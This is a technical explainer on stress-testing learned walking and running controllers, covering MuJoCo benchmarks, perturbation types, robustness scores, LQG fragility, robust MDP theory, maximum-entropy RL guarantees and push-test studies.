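# Robustness tests for learned walking and running controllers: pushes, terrain, changed dynamics and noisy sensors

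## What a robustness test of a walking controller measures

A robustness test of a walking controller measures how well the controller keeps a robot upright and moving when conditions differ from those it learned in, such as when someone shoves the robot, its torso is heavier, the floor is slippery or a sensor is noisy. Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. The learned controller is called a *policy*, a function that maps what the robot senses to what its motors do.

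In a *stress test*, researchers deliberately change the simulator or the robot and record how a trained policy behaves. Each change is called a *perturbation*. The policy does not learn during the test, a condition that *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) also uses to distinguish robustness from resilience.

### One simulated robot and its score

Hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. It moves inside MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. The exact rules are on Farama's *Hopper* page; Farama is the organization that maintains Gymnasium, the most widely used library of such test environments. Every 8 milliseconds the policy receives 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. It returns three numbers between −1 and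 1, which set the torques at the three joints. The reward for that step is

$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

where the 1 is a bonus for being upright, $v_t$ is the forward speed in meters per second and $a_t$ is the list of three torque commands.

An *episode* is one run from start to finish. It ends early, an event known as *termination*, if the torso sinks to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or if a sensed value becomes absurdly large. Otherwise the simulator stops it after 1,000 steps, or 8 simulated seconds. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode:

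$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

The torque term subtracts at most 3 points over a whole episode, so Hopper's return is almost entirely time upright plus distance covered. Farama lists a reward threshold of 3,800. A policy that survives all 1,000 steps (8 seconds) reaches that threshold at an average speed of about 2.8 m/s, while one that stands still for the same time gets about 1,000. Most algorithms weight later rewards less during training, using a discount factor slightly below 1, but benchmark tables normally report the plain sum.

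The unmodified simulator in which a policy trained is its *nominal environment*, and the return there is its *nominal return*, the usual benchmark score.

Walker2d adds a second leg to Hopper. According to Farama's *Walker2D* page, its policy receives 17 numbers and sets 6 torques under the same reward formula, but the torso may lean by one radian (57 degrees) before the episode ends. A stumble that counts as a fall for Hopper can therefore count as a recovery for Walker2d. The nominal environment also changed between versions. In versions 2 to 4, Walker2d's left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, and version 5 made them equal.

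Farama's *MuJoCo* overview lists the other standard bodies. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs (Farama calls it a quadruped), Ant is a three-dimensional robot with four legs, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional figure that runs. HumanoidStandup starts the same figure lying down. The list also includes a Swimmer and some pendulums and arms that do not walk. None of these bodies is a model of a real machine. Farama's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that the models date from around 2012 and are not realistic, though hundreds of papers have used them, and that version 5 can load models of commercial robots instead.

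Five training algorithms recur in the literature:

- TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) improves the policy in small steps, with a cap on how far one update may change its behavior.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) achieves similar caution more cheaply, by clipping the benefit an update can get from moving away from the old policy.
- DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of an action, and adjusts the policy toward actions with high estimates.
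- TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate.
- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) also uses critics, but its objective pays for randomness in the policy's actions as well as for return.

### Where a perturbation enters the loop

Policy, motors, body and sensors form a loop, and a tester can interfere at any point in it. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, break one turn of the loop into stages. In slightly simplified notation:

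$$o_t = f(s_t) + \varepsilon^o_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad u_t = g(a_t) + \varepsilon^u_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = h(s_t, u_t; \theta) + \varepsilon^s_t$$

The robot's true state is $s_t$. The sensors $f$ turn it into an observation $o_t$, the policy $\pi$ turns that into an action $a_t$, the motors $g$ turn the action into an actual force $u_t$, and physics $h$ produces the next state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the lasting properties of the body and ground, such as masses and friction, and each $\varepsilon$ is a random error.

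The table gives a Hopper setting for each point of entry. All the settings except the one for the starting state come from *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| Point of entry | What the tester changes | Example for Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Posture or velocity at the first step | A wider spread than the default ±0.005 |
| Observation | The numbers that reach the policy | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.10 |
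| Action | The command on its way to the motors | +0.05 on every motor |
| External force | Pushes, wind | 60 N on the torso for 12 steps, every 250 steps |
| Body and ground | Mass, friction, gravity, motor strength | Motors at 0.8 of normal strength |
| Timing | Delay in sensing or acting | Each command arrives one step (8 ms) late |

*Actuation latency* is the delay between a command and the force it produces at the joint. How to classify it is partly a matter of taste. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses only three classes (observation, action and environment) and puts time delays under observation, whereas Chen and colleagues make latency a class of its own.

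In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish the policy as a learned function from its implementation on the robot. A worn motor changes only the implementation. Their scheme, like the other two, also includes corrupted rewards. These matter a great deal while a policy is learning, but an ordinary frozen policy takes no reward as input, so in a stress test they could change only the robot's score.

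It matters where a disturbance enters the system, because good results at one point of entry do not carry over to the others. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness should name the component that changed. The word "robust" is hard to interpret without a qualifier such as "to 10% sensor noise".

### Noise and lasting shifts

Two tests that disturb the same quantity can be very different if the value changes more often in one than in the other. *Noise* takes a new random value at every time step, while a *domain shift* is a lasting difference between training and test conditions, such as a heavier torso. Zhao and colleagues tested both on the same simulator parameters. In one condition they redrew a parameter, such as the wind, at every time step, and in another they drew it once at the start of a trial and held it constant.

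A walking policy that tolerates random noise of a certain size may well fail under a constant offset of the same size, because constant errors add up instead of largely cancelling. Suppose every motor command is off by 0.05. If the sign of the error is random and independent from step to step, the sum of the errors after 1,000 steps is typically around $0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$. If the sign is always the same, the sum is 50. The gap is smaller in practice because the policy corrects itself as it goes, and a single unlucky draw of the noise can still topple a robot that has one foot in the air.

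A constant sensor bias is a lasting shift, just as a lasting change to the robot's body is. Chen and colleagues include an option that draws a sensor offset at the start of an episode and keeps it. Other disturbances persist but vary over time. In one of their Hopper tests, the motors weaken steadily from full strength to 0.8 times full strength over 1,000 steps. In another, motor strength cycles between 0.8 and 1.2 times full strength. A push is a short event with long undisturbed periods before and after it.

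A tester can also choose each disturbance to disrupt the controller as much as possible, rather than drawing it at random or using fixed settings. One way is to use an *adversary*, a second policy trained to make the first one fail.

### The common scores

The simplest score is the mean return under a shift. For a policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\theta$, the tester runs $N$ episodes and averages:

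$$\bar{R}(\pi, \theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Zhao and colleagues used 20 episodes per condition. They also trained 12 policies for each setting from different random seeds, since the same algorithm can produce a robust policy on one run and a fragile one on the next. If $\theta$ varies, for example because robots are built with slightly different masses, the average also covers that variation. Returns on Hopper and Ant are on different scales, so Chen and colleagues convert them before pooling, using $S = 100\,(\bar{R} - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are reference returns fixed for each task.

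Mean return inherits every quirk of the reward formula. The *success rate* avoids this by counting:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of episodes that reach the goal}}{N}$$

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) set Hopper and HalfCheetah a goal of covering 20 meters, which stays the same when the robot's torso is made heavier. They point out that the extra weight changes how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward in their simulator, even if it walks just as well.

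Push tests usually measure how often the robot avoids falling. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) applies a fixed force for a fixed time to a standing robot and reports the percentage of trials without a fall. Such a test needs a definition of a fall. In *ADP* (2026), a paper on humanoid locomotion, a robot has fallen if its torso touches something, its base drops below 0.30 m or its body tilts past about 53 degrees. Counting falls doesn't measure whether the robot keeps walking, so a robot that stops and stands still gets a perfect score.

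Both scores describe a single size of perturbation. To cover a range, a tester can plot mean return against perturbation size and take the *area under the curve*. With sizes $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$ at equal spacing $\Delta\sigma$, Zhao and colleagues compute

$$\text{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta\sigma \, \bar{R}(\pi, \sigma_n)$$

This suits a tester who does not know how strong the disturbance will be. It gives every strength in the range equal weight, so the result depends a good deal on the range chosen.

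The *worst-case return* ignores everything except the low point. The tester first fixes an *uncertainty set*, the range of simulator parameters or disturbances that the policy has to cope with, and then looks for the parameters with the lowest mean return. Zouitine and colleagues do this on an evenly spaced grid $G$:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in G} \bar{R}(\pi, \theta)$$

A grid with ten values each for friction, torso mass and thigh mass already requires 1,000 different simulators. The result can also slightly overstate the controller's robustness, because the true worst case may lie between two grid points.

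The last common score turns the question around and looks for the *smallest disturbance that causes a fall*:

$$d^*(\pi) = \min \{\, d : \text{the robot falls under a disturbance of size } d \,\}$$

For pushes, $d$ is normally the impulse, which is force multiplied by duration. The 60 N push in the table lasts 96 milliseconds, so it delivers about 5.8 newton-seconds. Because a large robot withstands more than a small one, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a study of the small biped Bolt, divides the largest impulse survived by the robot's weight and reports the result separately for each push direction. *ADP* uses a more forgiving threshold, the largest impulse at which more than 80% of trials succeed, so that one unlucky fall doesn't determine the score.

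All these thresholds rest on the assumption that a robot that falls at one level will fall at every higher level. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, struck a real humanoid with a pneumatic ram and found that a harder blow does not always have a worse outcome. A tester who stops at the first fall can therefore miss stronger pushes that the robot survives, and one who tries only a few strong pushes can miss a weaker push that knocks it over.

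### Two invented policies

The choice of score can decide which of two policies looks better. In an invented example, policies A and B control a body like Walker2d. In the nominal environment, A has a return of 5,000 and B has a return of 3,800. With a torso 20% heavier, A's return drops to 500 and B's to 3,500. This is a *ranking reversal*, in which the policy with the higher nominal return does worse under perturbation.

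The other scores depend on what happens between the two endpoints. Suppose A is unaffected up to 15% and then collapses, while B declines evenly:

| Extra torso mass | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Policy B | 3,800 | 3,725 | 3,650 | 3,575 | 3,500 |

B has a much higher worst-case return, 3,500 to A's 500. B also does better on the smallest disturbance that causes a fall, assuming that A's collapse is a fall and that B stays up throughout. But A has the larger area under the curve, 1,025 to 912.5. If A's return had instead declined evenly from 5,000 to 500, its area would be only 687.5 and B would lead on that measure too, even though A's returns at both endpoints would be unchanged. A tester who stopped at 15% would have found A better on every return-based score and seen no sign of its collapse just beyond that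 level.

A mean return of 500 can result from different patterns of falls. A policy that runs at 4 m/s earns about 5 points per step, so policy A may fall after 100 steps (0.8 seconds) in every episode, or it may complete one episode in ten and fall almost immediately in the other nine. The success rate is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

Which policy is better depends on how many robots carry the heavier torso. If that fraction is $p$ and the other robots are nominal, the expected return is $5000 - 4500p$ for A and $3800 - 300p$ for B. The two are equal at $p = 2/7$, and A earns more on average below that. Real comparisons also involve a trade-off between return and robustness, and Zhao and colleagues found that picking algorithms by training return often favors the less robust ones. The break-even fraction also depends on how the reward treats falls. In Hopper and Walker2d,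 a robot that falls loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, with no penalty for damage. If repair costs count too, B becomes the better choice well below $p = 2/7$.

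## Theory: why an optimal controller can still be fragile

A controller can be the best possible one for its nominal environment and still fail after a small change, so Policy A in the last example was not necessarily badly trained. Control engineers have known this since the 1970s from problems simple enough to solve exactly.

### An optimal controller with a 1% margin

A *linear-quadratic regulator* is the optimal controller for a system that obeys linear equations, when the cost is a quadratic function of the deviation from a target and of the control effort. If the controller has access to the full state, the system is guaranteed to settle back to its target even if the actuator is anywhere from half as strong as the designer assumed to arbitrarily many times stronger. Engineers call this tolerance the *gain margin*. The guarantee holds only in continuous time, but the margins of a controller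 that acts at intervals, as Hopper's does every 8 milliseconds, approach the continuous-time ones as the interval shrinks.

Most machines cannot measure their full state. The standard solution is to estimate it with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a model of the system alongside the real one and corrects the model's state with each noisy measurement. A regulator that acts on this estimate is an *LQG controller* (linear-quadratic-Gaussian). It is also optimal, because no controller with the same measurements has a lower average cost. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

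The counterexample has a state of two numbers, one control $u$ and one measurement $y$:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $w$ is random noise of intensity $\sigma$ that disturbs the system, and $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. Without control, both numbers grow exponentially. The optimal controller sets $u = -f(\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2)$, where the hats mark the filter's estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the measurement error. The two gains are

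$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both square roots are 8 and both gains are 10.

Now suppose the real actuator multiplies every command by $m$, while the filter still assumes $m = 1$. Deviations from the target grow or shrink as $e^{st}$, where $s$ is a root of

$$s^4 + 16s^3 + 66s^2 + \big(16 + 200(m-1)\big)s + 1 - 100(m-1) = 0$$

The system is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. The last coefficient reaches zero at $m = 1.01$, so an actuator more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable under this optimal controller. The full stability test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) gives a lower limit of about $m = 0.93$. A regulator with the same gain $f = 10$ but exact knowledge of the state gives $s^2 + (10m-2)s + 1 = 0$, which is stable for every $m$ above 0.2.

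The tolerance can be even smaller than 1%. The upper limit is $1 + 1/(df)$, so with $q = \sigma = 9{,}996$ the gains $d$ and $f$ are both 102 and the tolerance is about 0.01%. This fragility comes from the filter's model, which includes the actuator. When the actuator is stronger than modeled, the filter mispredicts the effect of the controller's commands, and the two large gains feed the error back into the system.

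Just past the limit, the failure is slow enough that a short test could easily miss it. At 2% too strong, a deviation doubles only about every 16 time units, whereas without control it would grow almost threefold in a single unit.

This controller is optimal for a system with random noise in both its motion and its sensor, yet a small lasting shift still destabilizes it. Designing for more noise can narrow the margin further, because a larger $\sigma$ raises $d$. Doyle remarked that engineers had often regarded such changes as ways to make a design less sensitive. The margin also depends heavily on where the assumed noise enters. If the same noise enters only through the actuator, so that $w$ disappears from the first equation, the optimal filter has different gains and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 13%. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter design along these lines,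 accepting that the filter would no longer be optimal for the real noise.

The robustness guarantee for a regulator with full state information covers changes at the actuator, but not changes in the controlled system itself, such as a heavier torso. Holmberg's *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins"* discusses an example by Zhang and Fu in which such a regulator has an arbitrarily small margin when the controlled system varies.

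### Optimizing for the worst case

If optimizing for one model produces fragile controllers, an obvious response is to optimize for a whole set of models. The usual framework for reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, in which an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and earns a reward $r$. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single $p$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the goal is to find

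$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is the *max-min objective*: pick the policy whose worst-case return is highest. The idea goes back to at least 1973, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the field. Most current work builds on two treatments from the early 2000s, Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

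Both solve the problem by changing one step of a classical method. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the best expected return from there on. In an ordinary Markov decision process it equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over $p$ and maximized over actions. The *robust Bellman operator* adds a minimum:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

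A program starts from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies this update to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 passes are enough to remove 99% of it. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe the uncertainty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and find the inner minimum by a one-dimensional search. They conclude that robustness then adds practically no computing time.

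The update works because the worst $p$ can be chosen separately for each state and action. Iyengar calls this property *rectangularity* and treats it as a form of independence, in which an adversary's choice now does not limit its later choices. Walking robots lack this property because the mass of the torso affects every transition at once. A torso cannot be heavy when the left foot is down and light when the right foot is down. Zouitine and colleagues therefore describe the uncertainty sets in their MuJoCo benchmark as non-rectangular.

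A designer could treat the set as rectangular by letting the mass change at every step. The resulting guarantee is valid but pessimistic, since it covers disturbances that no real robot will meet. Grand-Clément proves that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. That result concerns sets with many linked unknowns. A grid search over two or three physical parameters is still feasible, which is why benchmarks use grid search.

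### Fixed for the episode or chosen at every step

An adversary that picks one $p$ and keeps it is weaker than one that can pick again at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui call the first case stationary uncertainty and the second time-varying uncertainty. The stationary version better matches a robot with a heavier torso, but they found it hard to solve, so they solved the time-varying version as a conservative substitute.

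How much this matters depends on whether the policy can learn something useful during the episode. An example from Grand-Clément works like a choice between two unlabeled buttons, one leading to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing. The system then returns to the start. If the wiring is fixed, a policy with memory can press a button at random, see where it leads and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this guarantees an expected return of 4.29. If an adversary can swap the wires before every press, memory doesn't help, and the best option is to toss a coin each time, which gives an expected return of 2.37. A policy without memory gets 2.37 in both cases.

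For a walking robot, this means a policy with memory may be able to work out from its first few steps that the torso is heavy, and adjust. A purely reactive policy needs a single way of moving that copes with every mass in the set. When each state and action has its own uncertainty, the distinction largely disappears. Iyengar proved that a policy without memory then has the same worst-case value against both adversaries. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that, with discounting, the gap between the two optimal values shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, even for policies that may change over time. Memory helps in the button example because a single unknown controls both buttons.

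### Average return and worst-case return

Zouitine and colleagues point out that domain randomization, which trains on a random mixture of simulators, maximizes the average return over the uncertainty set. The policy with the best average can have a poor worst case, so domain randomization does not solve the max-min problem.

Suppose that 90% of robots have the nominal torso and 10% have one that is 20% heavier. A designer can tune the gait for any extra mass $x$, in percent, and a robot with extra mass $\theta$ then gets a return of $5000 - 10(x-\theta)^2$. These are the results of three invented choices:

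| Gait tuned for | Nominal robots | Heavy robots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (nominal training) | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 2% (best average) | 4,960 | 1,760 | 4,640 |
| 10% (best worst case) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Tuning the controller for the mean extra mass, 2%, gives the highest average return. Max-min training instead maximizes the lowest return by tuning for the midpoint of the mass range, however rare heavy robots are. In this example, that lowers the average return by 640 points but raises the lowest return from 1,760 to 4,000.

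The max-min choice is also very sensitive to the most extreme cases in the set. If the designer adds a 40% heavier torso as a precaution, the choice moves to 20%, and the nominal robots' return falls to 1,000 even if no such torso exists. Some methods compromise by maximizing the average return over the worst few percent of cases, which is called the conditional value at risk. Others approximate the max-min solution by training the policy against a learned adversary, though this training can be unstable even in linear systems.

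### What randomness in the policy guarantees

A policy may gain some robustness without an adversary or a set of simulators. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, the family of methods that includes SAC, rewards a policy for return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its actions, a measure of how random they are. Researchers had long suspected that this makes policies robust, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved a version of the claim in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

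Let $J(\pi; p, r)$ be the expected return plus entropy for policy $\pi$, dynamics $p$ and reward $r$, with $\alpha = 1$ and episodes of $T$ steps. In slightly rearranged form, the theorem is

$$\min_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}} J(\pi; \tilde{p}, r) \;\ge\; T \exp\big( J(\pi; p, \bar{r}) \big), \qquad \bar{r} = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$$

The left side is the worst score under altered dynamics $\tilde{p}$. The right side is a score in the nominal environment under a different, more pessimistic reward $\bar{r}$, which contains the logarithm of the original reward and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the next state. Maximizing the right side therefore raises a lower bound on the left side.

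Without the entropy terms, the right side is roughly $T$ times the geometric mean of the rewards, so a few steps with very low rewards reduce it sharply. Nine steps with a reward of 4 and one with a reward of 0.04 have an ordinary mean of 3.6 but a geometric mean of 2.5.

The set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$ contains the dynamics that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a)}{\tilde{p}(s' \mid s_t,a)}\, da\, ds' \Big] \le \epsilon$$

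Making a normally likely transition unlikely uses up much of the adversary's limit $\epsilon$. The limit applies to the expected total, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Eysenbach and Levine also proved that, for discrete actions, $\epsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, which suggests that more random policies withstand larger disturbances.

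The theorem covers less than its title might suggest:

- The guarantee is for $r$, while the training has to use $\bar{r}$. Someone who trains SAC on an ordinary reward gets a guarantee for a different one, roughly $e^{T}$ raised to the power of the ordinary reward. With $T = 1{,}000$, an extra 0.01 points on one step multiplies that other reward by about 22,000.
- The reward must be positive at every step. Steps lost to a fall, if they count as zero, violate this.
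- The adversary cannot simply shift where the system goes. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine found that a constant shift carries an infinite penalty unless the adversary also increases the noise. MuJoCo's physics has no noise, so the theorem does not strictly cover a heavier torso there.
- The link between entropy and $\epsilon$ weakens for continuous actions, whose entropy can be negative. Hopper's torques run from −1 to 1, and a policy that spreads its commands evenly over less than half of that range already has negative entropy, so the lower bound on $\epsilon$ becomes useless.

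The same paper includes an exception to the advice to add entropy. When the reward changes rather than the dynamics, a policy trained with a larger $\alpha$ is guaranteed to withstand a smaller set of altered rewards around a given training reward.

The experiments are more encouraging. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, then changed the robots' masses. They averaged over 30 episodes and repeated the test with 5 random seeds. With a large $\alpha$, maximum-entropy training was at least competitive with two adversarial training methods that Tessler and colleagues had designed for robustness. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the adversarial methods used the older DDPG algorithm and smaller networks. When Eysenbach and Levine enlarged those networks, most results barely changed, but one of the adversarial methods became the best on Hopper at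 high masses.

Several of their other tests used robot arms. In one, they moved a puck partway through a pushing task, and only the policy with the largest $\alpha$ coped with the bigger displacements. In another, they used a search algorithm to find the worst place to move the hole in a peg-insertion task. The maximum-entropy and standard policies both succeeded almost every time for small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 to 2 cm, and neither worked beyond that. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole and the standard policy only one. This explanation is convincing for an arm that can go around an obstacle, but it is less clear how many alternative routes a one-legged hopper has when its torso gets heavier.

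### Contacts, neural networks and unmeasured sets

A linear model describes small movements around a steady state, such as a robot balancing on the spot. But when a robot walks, its equations of motion change abruptly each time a foot lands or lifts off. A slightly heavier torso can make the foot land earlier, and from then on the equations differ from the ones the designer expected. Gain margins computed for standing are therefore weak evidence of robustness in walking.

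Robust Markov decision processes can represent contacts because they allow any transition probabilities. But the exact method needs a value for every state, and dividing the range of each of Hopper's 11 observed numbers into just ten bins gives 100 billion states. The method also assumes that the policy sees the true state, so handling sensor noise, which removed the guarantee in Doyle's example, requires a more complicated theory.

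In practice, a neural network replaces the table of values. Adjusting the network for one state also changes its output for others, so the proof that every pass reduces the error no longer applies. The inner minimum is also approximate, and if the search misses the worst disturbance, the computed worst-case return is too high. Zouitine and colleagues note that the methods with the best theoretical support generally do not scale to complex benchmarks.

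All of these guarantees also depend on a chosen uncertainty set. For small problems, the set can be built from observed transitions, as Iyengar does, so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. With ten possible next states and 100 observations of a given action in a given state, a 95% set has a radius of about 0.085 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and four times as much data reduces it to a quarter of that. The worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on the true return if the set contains the true probabilities.

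Such a set accounts for having too few observations of one unchanging system, but not for a gearbox that wears out or a patch of wet grass that was never in the data. Researchers choose a range for those changes by judgment. In the benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, the torso mass of HumanoidStandup can vary 160-fold, from 0.1 to 16 in the simulator's units.

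## Push tests and changed starting postures

Testers also use judgment to choose the range of pushes, but they can at least state that range in physical units and compare it across robots.

### The physics of a push

The impulse $J$ of a push (force times duration), divided by the body mass $m$, gives the robot's change in velocity if nothing else acts on it:

$$\Delta v = \frac{J}{m}$$

An impulse of 50 newton-seconds (N·s) changes the velocity of a 50 kg humanoid by 1 m/s and that of a 15 kg four-legged robot by 3.3 m/s. The real change is usually smaller because the feet push back against the ground while the force is acting. In simulation, some testers set the velocity change directly instead of applying a force.

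A push leaves the robot in an unusual posture and moving at an unusual velocity. A policy without memory then responds just as it would if an episode had started in that state. Push tests and tests with changed starting postures therefore measure much the same thing, which is how far a robot can stray from its usual motion and still recover.

Two pushes with the same impulse can have very different results, partly because of their direction. A robot can recover from a forward push by stepping forward, but when it is pushed toward its standing leg, its free leg is on the wrong side. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a policy for Atalante, a walking exoskeleton. In simulation, the policy absorbed small pushes with the ankles or hips and responded to strong pushes from the front or back with steps and jumps. When pushed from the side, it twisted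 the standing foot, alternating between heel and toes, and used the other leg for balance. It withstood about 190 N·s from the front or back, which is a change in velocity of roughly 1.4 m/s for the exoskeleton and dummy, which together weigh about 135 kg.

A push through the center of mass moves the body without rotating it, but a push with impulse $J$ that passes at a distance $d$ from the center of mass also adds angular momentum $Jd$. A shove at the shoulders therefore tips a robot more than an equal shove at the hips.

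The timing of a push within the stride matters because an unbalanced body falls faster and faster. A common simplified model treats the robot as a point mass at constant height $h$ above a single point of support. If a push gives the mass a speed $v$ while it is directly over the standing foot, an immediate step of length $v\sqrt{h/g}$ would stop it, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a mass 0.9 m high and a push of 1 m/s, that is 30 cm. The required step grows exponentially with time, reaching 1.1 m after 0.4 seconds. A push just before the free foot lands leaves no time to move the landing point, so the robot must correct a whole step later, when the error is much larger.

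### Policies that never felt a push in training

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tested how benchmark policies cope with pushes and how simple a policy could be and still score well. Their simplest policy was linear, with each torque a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. It needed only 36 parameters for Hopper. A richer version, the RBF policy, first passed the observations through a few hundred fixed random sine functions. On Hopper, the linear policy scored 3,651, the RBF policy 3,810 and a neural network trained with TRPO 3,668. On Walker2d, they scored 5,234, 5,867 and 5,594 respectively.

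The policies that earned these high scores tolerated very little disturbance. The walker moved well if it started upright and close to its normal stride, but a small nudge made it fall, and it could not get up. The simulated swimmer could not turn back after a change of heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues called such policies "trajectory centric" because they work only near the path the robot followed in training. The researchers blamed the benchmarks' nearly identical starting postures and early termination, which give a policy almost no practice in recovering.

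They then changed the training. They started some walker episodes with the robot lying on the ground and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell. The new reward for Hopper and Walker2d increased with forward speed and decreased when the torso was far from its normal height, so getting up raised the reward. They also made some robots heavier or weaker.

The push test compared three training setups: the usual early termination, no termination with nearly identical starting postures, and no termination with varied starting postures. All robots started the test in the same state. A force then pushed the walker or hopper along its direction of travel for 0.5 seconds, and the score was the distance covered. None of the policies had been trained with pushes. Varied starting postures were important for the best results, and the RBF policy was more robust than the linear one.

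A robot that falls, gets up and carries on can still score well on distance, so the experiment is stronger evidence of recovery in a broad sense than of staying upright. It does show that a policy can learn to handle pushes without being pushed during training, which makes sense if a push is just another way to put the robot in an unusual state.

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, also trained without pushes but got far sturdier policies. They taught simulated characters to imitate recordings of human movement. To test a policy, they pushed the pelvis of a 45 kg humanoid for 0.2 seconds, halfway through a cycle of the movement, and raised the force in steps of 10 N until the character fell. The table gives the largest force it tolerated, with the corresponding velocity change in brackets:

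| Skill | Forward push | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 720 N (3.2 m/s) | 300 N (1.3 m/s) |
| Walk | 240 N (1.1 m/s) | 300 N (1.3 m/s) |
| Spinkick | 690 N (3.1 m/s) | 600 N (2.7 m/s) |
| Backflip | 440 N (2.0 m/s) | 100 N (0.4 m/s) |
| Cartwheel | 200 N (0.9 m/s) | 470 N (2.1 m/s) |

For running, a 720 N push lasting 0.2 seconds delivers an impulse of 144 N·s, which would change the 45 kg character's velocity by 3.2 m/s. The character tolerated three times as much forward force when running as when walking, but the same sideways force. This doesn't establish that running is safer, because each gait was tested at only one moment in its cycle, and the timing may have favored running.

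### Why the two studies differ

Peng and colleagues suspected that their policies were robust largely because of exploration noise, the random variation that a training algorithm adds to a policy's actions to discover better ones. This noise constantly knocks the robot slightly off course, so the policy has to learn small corrections. But Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained with random actions, and their standard policies were brittle. One reason may be that their algorithm could reduce the noise as training went on, whereas the noise in *DeepMimic* had a fixed size.

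Other differences seem at least as important:

- **Starting states.** Each *DeepMimic* episode began at a random point in the recorded movement, so the policy practiced from every phase of the stride.
- **Termination.** *DeepMimic* also ended episodes early, but only when a part such as the torso or head touched the ground. Hopper's episodes end at a lean of 11 degrees. The *DeepMimic* policies could therefore experience, and learn to correct, much larger stumbles.
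- **Motor commands.** The benchmark policies set torques directly. A *DeepMimic* policy set target angles, and a simple controller at each joint pulled the limb toward its target like a damped spring. Some resistance to a push was thus built in before the policy reacted at all.
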